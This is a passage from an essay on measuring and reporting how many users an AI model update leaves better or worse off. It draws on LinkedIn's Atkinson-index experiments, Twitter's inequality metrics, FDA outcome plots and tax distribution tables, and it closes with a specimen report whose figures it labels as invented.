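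Compensation would let the developer keep the gains and make up for the losses. If the points were money, the user who gained 20 could pay 1.5 to each of the nine who lost 1. The winner would still be 6.5 ahead, and everyone else 0.5 ahead. Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, which two economists developed in the 1930s, a change counts as efficient if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Zerbe considers this a weak justification because it ignores whether compensation is feasible and whether anyone will pay it.

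According to Zerbe and Scott, finding the losers, measuring their losses and paying them often costs more than the net gain. With a model update, the developer usually can't identify the losers. It could instead give every user a credit worth 1 point, which would cover each loser's loss. This would cost 10 points for every ten users, half of what the winner gains, but the developer would have to pay for it or recover the money from the winners, perhaps by charging for the new model's best features.

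Compensation can also reveal harm that would otherwise go unreported. Zerbe gives the example of tuberculosis in cattle, where the British and American governments destroyed infected animals and paid the farmers for them. Without the payments, farmers were much less likely to report the disease, and it spread further. Paying users for proven losses might likewise encourage them to report harm that a developer would otherwise miss, although harm from a model's answer is harder to verify than disease in cattle.

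## What a report on a model update should show

Whatever rule a developer follows, outsiders can check its claims about an update only if it publishes the right evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Users benefit on average" | The average effect is positive | An A/B test in which the confidence interval for the difference in mean outcomes per user is above zero |
| "The typical user benefits" | The median effect is positive | A lower limit above zero for the median effect (a rise in the group's median is not enough) |
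| "Most users benefit" | More than half of the individual effects are positive | The same lower limit for the median effect |
| "Few users are harmed" | The share made worse off is small, or severe harm is rare | An upper limit on that share, or on the rate of severe harm |

If "typical" means the median effect, "the typical user benefits" and "most users benefit" are the same claim. But many readers will take "typical" to mean "average", so a report should avoid the word. "Few users are harmed" is also ambiguous. An update that takes a few minutes a week from 40% of users harms many people slightly, while one that causes 1 user in 1,000 to lose a job harms few people severely. A report should give separate figures for slight and severe harms.

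### What AI developers publish now

AI developers mostly publish figures about how their models behave, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of poor or sycophantic responses. OpenAI's estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis count people, but they don't compare an old model with a new one. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists benchmark scores and changes in automated safety tests since the previous model. None of these figures shows how many users an update left better or worse off.

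Neither the EU's AI Act nor the code of practice that accompanies it requires a developer to publish how many users an update left better or worse off. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The code concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### LinkedIn's inequality tests

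LinkedIn looks beyond averages in its own A/B tests. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why with ten users who each visit a website once a day. A new feature could double the average number of visits by doubling everyone's, or by more than quadrupling some users' visits while the others visit less.

To tell such cases apart, LinkedIn uses the Atkinson index, a measure of income inequality that the economist Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970. If xᵢ is user i's outcome and n is the number of users, the index is

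A = 1 − [(1/n) × Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / mean of xᵢ

The Atkinson index is zero when everyone has the same outcome, and higher values mean more inequality. The parameter ε (epsilon) represents how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. At ε = 0 they care only about the total, and as ε rises they give more weight to the lowest outcomes. At ε = 1 the usual formula would require dividing by zero, so analysts instead divide the geometric mean of the outcomes by their arithmetic mean and subtract the result from one.

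If every user had an outcome equal to the mean multiplied by 1 − A, the decision-maker would consider that just as good as the actual distribution. Suppose the unequal feature leaves four of the ten users with 4.7 visits a day and the other six with 0.2. The mean is 2, the same as if everyone's visits had doubled.

| ε | Atkinson index | Equally good number of visits for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
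| 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.32 |

A manager with an ε of 0.5 would still prefer this feature to the original outcome of one visit each, but a manager with an ε of 1 would reject it.

LinkedIn finds a manager's ε by asking them to choose between simple distributions. Suppose two people share 100 visits, 80 for one and 20 for the other. The manager says what smaller total, split equally, would be just as good. An answer of 90 corresponds to an ε of 0.5, and an answer of 80 to an ε of 1.

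Saint-Jacques and colleagues take a rise of 0.01 in the index to mean that the manager would rather give up 1% of all visits than release the feature. This is accurate only when the index starts near zero. In their formula, an outcome's value is total visits multiplied by 1 minus the index, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 is as bad as losing 2% of visits.

A test on only some users can also give the wrong impression of inequality across the whole site. For example, a site might have equal numbers of members who visit 1, 8 and 10 times a month, and test a feature only on the two more active groups. The feature raises the 8 visits to 10 and changes nothing else. With an ε of 1, the index falls from 0.006 to zero within the test but rises from 0.32 to 0.34 across the site, because the least active members are now further behind. LinkedIn therefore estimates the effect on the whole membership as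 well.

Each month LinkedIn analyses all its experiments and picks out those with the largest effects on inequality in either direction. A team then meets the people who ran them, asks whether they intended the effect, and records the result. If inequality rose, the team usually recommends looking for the groups that account for the increase, such as members in particular countries or with few contacts. According to *LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site* (Kahn, 2020), managers must consider these results but don't have to act on them.

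In one experiment, a feature called Instant Job Notifications, which alerts suitable job seekers within minutes of a new posting, reduced inequality. Saint-Jacques and colleagues report that engagement rose by 6.72% among poorly connected members and 2.66% among well-connected ones. They suggest that poorly connected members had been less likely to hear about these jobs from contacts. Early notice may also have helped people who hold back when a job already has many applicants. The feature also spread applications more evenly across job postings.

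LinkedIn multiplied the published percentages by a random number to keep the real ones confidential. The number was positive, so readers can trust the direction of each change but not its size. If LinkedIn used the same number throughout, the poorly connected members' percentage gain was about 2.5 times as large.

Saint-Jacques and colleagues analysed thousands of experiments and concluded that changes with no detectable average effect often still affected some users. In one case, promoting a feature did not harm the rest of the site on average but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. Kahn reports that even a new background colour, or resetting passwords by text message instead of email, could affect some users differently.

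If a change alters the distribution of outcomes but leaves the mean exactly the same, some users must have lost. In a real test, however, an average effect too small to detect may not be exactly zero, and inequality can appear to change by chance. Among 1,000 changes that affected nobody, about 50 would show a significant effect on inequality at the usual 5% level. LinkedIn doesn't say how many of its changes were "neutral", so readers can't work out how many of them would show such an effect by chance.

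### Twitter's comparison, and what every such index misses

Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, tested seven inequality measures on Twitter data. They counted how often people viewed, liked, shared or otherwise interacted with the posts of more than 100 million authors in August 2021. For every type of interaction, the top 1% of authors received more than 70% of the total. The table shows some of their ratings of these measures.

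| Measure | Easy to interpret | Stable across samples | Separates different distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share held by the top X% | High | High | High |
| Gini index (average gap between pairs of people, relative to the mean) | Low | High | Medium |
| Atkinson index | Low | High | Medium |
| Ratio of a high percentile to a low one | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Ratio of the top group's share to the bottom group's | Medium | Low | Medium |
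| Share of people at the bottom who together hold as much as the top X% | Medium | High | Low |
| Point at which the bottom and top groups hold equal amounts | High | High | Low |

The share held by the top X% was the best measure overall. People can understand "the top 1% of authors get 95% of all impressions" without explanation, but few know what a change of 0.02 in the Gini index means. The ratios often could not be calculated because the bottom fifth of authors received no likes or replies, which made the denominator zero.

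None of these measures requires demographic data. In *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group*, Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) recommend them as a possible substitute when a company can't directly compare the average outcomes of demographic groups. Lazovich and colleagues warn that the measures can't fully replace such comparisons and work best when less inequality is clearly an improvement.

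All seven describe how unequal outcomes are within each group of an A/B test, but none can show how many users lost. In the earlier five-user example, the mean rises, the top user's share falls from 33% to 31%, and the Atkinson index (ε = 0.5) falls from 0.063 to 0.045. A company using LinkedIn's method would therefore conclude that the update improved both the average and equality, even though four of the five users lost.

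A worse index also doesn't prove that anyone lost. In the example with 1, 8 and 10 visits, inequality rose across the site even though no member visited less. The index can also improve because the highest outcomes fall. LinkedIn found that sending fewer notifications to its most engaged members reduced inequality. If an AI update harmed only the most successful users, the index would improve too.

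### Changes in patients and in tax bills

Drug regulators look at how much each patient changes. In its 2009 guidance on outcomes that patients report themselves, such as pain, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggests plotting a cumulative distribution for each group in a trial. Each curve shows the share of patients whose score has changed by a given amount or less since the start of the trial. Comparing the curves helps reviewers see whether a better average reflects different responses in different kinds of patients. C-Path (2013), a non-profit that works on drug development, also warns in its slides that a difference in means may mask important changes for individual patients.

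Because the plot shows the whole distribution, it doesn't require a threshold for how large a change counts as a benefit. If a company wants a threshold, the FDA's 2023 draft guidance recommends basing it on what patients consider meaningful. For example, researchers can compare changes in a symptom score with patients' own reports that they feel "a little better" or "much better". The threshold for getting worse may differ from the one for improving. A developer could similarly ask users how large a change in minutes or points they would notice.

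A patient's change since the start of a trial doesn't measure the drug's effect on that patient, because some patients would have improved or worsened anyway. Suppose 20% of patients get worse on a drug and 30% get worse on a placebo. The share of patients who got worse on the drug but would not have on the placebo could be anything from 0 to 20%. Plotting changes therefore doesn't remove the need for bounds.

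Tax analysts can count the households that gain or lose from a new law because they can calculate each household's tax under both the old law and the new one. The Tax Policy Center's *Distributional Analysis of the Conference Agreement* (2017) did this for the US tax law of that year. It forecast that in 2027, after most of the law's cuts to individual income tax were due to expire, the law would lower taxes on average but raise them for most households.

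| Taxpayers in 2027 | Share paying less | Average cut | Share paying more | Average increase | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle fifth by income | 24.4% | $520 | 69.7% | $150 | −$30 |
| Top 1% | 75.9% | $39,690 | 23.8% | $1,250 | −$29,820 |
| All | 25.2% | $1,540 | 53.4% | $180 | −$290 |

Although the average taxpayer would have paid less, more than half would have paid more. In the middle fifth by income, the average was a small cut, but about 70% would have paid more. Comparing average effects by income group would therefore have hidden most of the people who would have paid more. The table covers only the provisions that the analysts could assign to particular taxpayers. With the other provisions included, the average cut for all taxpayers would have been $160, and the middle fifth would have paid an average of $20 more.

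The forecast did not come true, because Congress passed another tax law before 2027. CBPP's *Republican Megabill Tax Provisions Are Skewed to the Rich* estimates that under the newer law, the average household earning less than $50,000 will get a tax cut of about $250 in 2027. The Tax Policy Center still reports both the share of households that would get a cut and the size of the average cut. Gleckman's *House Tax Cuts Would Benefit Most, But Tilt To Highest-Income Households* gives the center's estimates that under a 2025 bill, more than eight in ten households would get a tax cut and the average cut would be about $2,900.

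The tax tables treat a change of less than $10 as no change, and a similar threshold would be useful to AI developers because it keeps trivial gains and losses out of the count. The Congressional Research Service's *What Share of Taxpayers Would See a Tax Decrease* also notes an important omission in the tables, which is that an average increase or cut can't show how much the amounts vary within a large group. An average increase of $180 could include a few households that owe thousands more. Reporting the average change for the worst-affected tenth would help to show this.

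### A specimen report

The example below uses invented figures for an imaginary tutoring app with 2 million users. The developer randomly assigned 100,000 users to each version of the model for 12 weeks. In a separate 16-week study, 5,000 volunteers used each version for eight weeks, with the weeks in random order.

| Item | Result (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Weekly quiz score from 0 to 100, averaged over weeks 9 to 12 |
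| Unit of averaging | Each user counts once (if each quiz counted once, the average effect would be +1.6) |
| Average effect | +1.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.1) |
| Subgroup average effects | +1.5 for the 80% of users who study in English, −1.0 for the 20% who study in other languages |
| Share made worse off, from the A/B test alone | Between 1% and 95% |
| Individual effects in the switching study, corrected for noise | 31% lost more than 1 point, 19% changed by 1 point or less, 50% gained more than 1 point |
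| Worst-tenth average in the switching study | −6.0 points |
| Severe harm | No cases among 30,000 users checked, so a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence |
| Users lost to follow-up | 8% with the old version, 10% with the new one |

The range of 1% to 95% is wide even though earlier scores explain three quarters of the variation in this example. The lower limit is above zero only because scores fell among students working in languages other than English. At least 4% of those students, or about 1% of all users, must have been worse off after the update.

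In the switching study, the measured changes have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, or 4.0 after correcting for noise. The example assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve, so a real developer should first check whether the measured changes look skewed.

On that assumption, 40% of volunteers are worse off. But the study can't reliably separate people who lost less than a point from people who gained less than a point, so the true share could be anywhere from 31% to 50%. The report therefore gives the share who gained more than 1 point and the share who lost more than 1 point, and puts everyone else in a middle group.

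The developer can say that scores rose on average, but it should not say that most users benefit, because the gains and losses of the middle 19% are too small to measure. It also can't say that few users are harmed, because nearly a third of the volunteers lost more than a point. An accurate announcement might read: "Scores rose by 1 point on average. In a separate study, about half of the students gained more than a point and three in ten lost more than a point. Students working in languages other than English did worse on average." The report should also describe how the study worked, because volunteers may differ from other users and switching every week misses effects that build up slowly.

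The upper limit on severe harm comes from the rule of three. In an app with 2 million users, that limit is still consistent with up to 200 users being severely harmed, or more if reviewers miss some cases. The report should also define severe harm and explain how reviewers looked for it.

Users who leave are easy to overlook because they have no later scores, but their departure is itself a result. 92% of users stayed with the old version and 90% with the new one, so at least 2% would have stayed if given the old version but left if given the new one. Suppose the users who stayed averaged 60 points with the old version and 61 with the new one. If those who left either version would have scored 10 points below those who stayed with it, the average effect falls from +1.0 to +0.8. If only those who left the new version would have scored 10 points lower, the effect falls to zero. The FDA recommends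 that drug companies plan at least two such checks before a trial begins. It also wants researchers to keep collecting results from patients who stop taking the drug, which for a developer would mean surveying people who have left.

### Privacy, cost, noise and commercial secrecy

A published report need not identify anyone, because every figure in it covers thousands of people, and the developer can leave out any subgroup so small that its members could be identified. Inside the company, the A/B test uses only outcomes that the developer already records. LinkedIn told Kahn that it lacks data on many members' ethnicity or religion, yet it can still calculate its inequality index. A developer can also calculate bounds on the share of users made worse off without such data.

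Looking for severe harm is more intrusive, because a person or a model has to read conversations. The developer could limit this to users who agree, but people with the most serious problems may be the least willing. Automated classifiers reduce how much human reviewers have to read but make more mistakes.

The calculations take few resources. LinkedIn computes its index for thousands of simultaneous experiments and has published the code. The index requires only sums of powers of users' outcomes, so many computers can share the work. Simple bounds require only the distribution of outcomes in each group. A switching study takes many more resources because the developer has to run both models and follow the same people for months, so it makes sense for a major release but not for every small change.

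A stronger objection is that a company that compares many outcomes and subgroups will find some apparent harm by chance. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques, 2022) describes how LinkedIn handled this in a later system that alerts staff when an experiment makes groups such as men and women more or less equally represented. The system divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, a result needs a p-value below 0.000005, so an effect has to be about 2.3 times as large as it would with a single comparison to count as significant. This prevents most false alarms but also misses many real effects.

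LinkedIn also searches the flagged experiments for subgroups that responded differently, and often finds none. Friedberg and colleagues explain that such differences are hard to detect, so a failed search is weak evidence that an update affected everyone alike. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing a few outcomes and subgroups before the test begins and publishing the results for all of them. It should also give intervals and bounds, so readers can tell a small effect from an uncertain one.

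Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to publish nothing. The specimen report reveals neither revenue nor how the model works, and a company that wants to hide the size of its user base can give percentages instead of counts. LinkedIn's method of multiplying its results by a random number hides more, but it would make a ceiling on severe harm useless because readers couldn't tell the actual amounts. A developer could instead show the exact figures to an independent auditor, who would publish only which of the developer's claims the figures support.

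Some developers will still worry that competitors would advertise the share of users the update made worse off. A company can avoid publishing that share if it claims only that users benefited on average, and doesn't say that most of them did.
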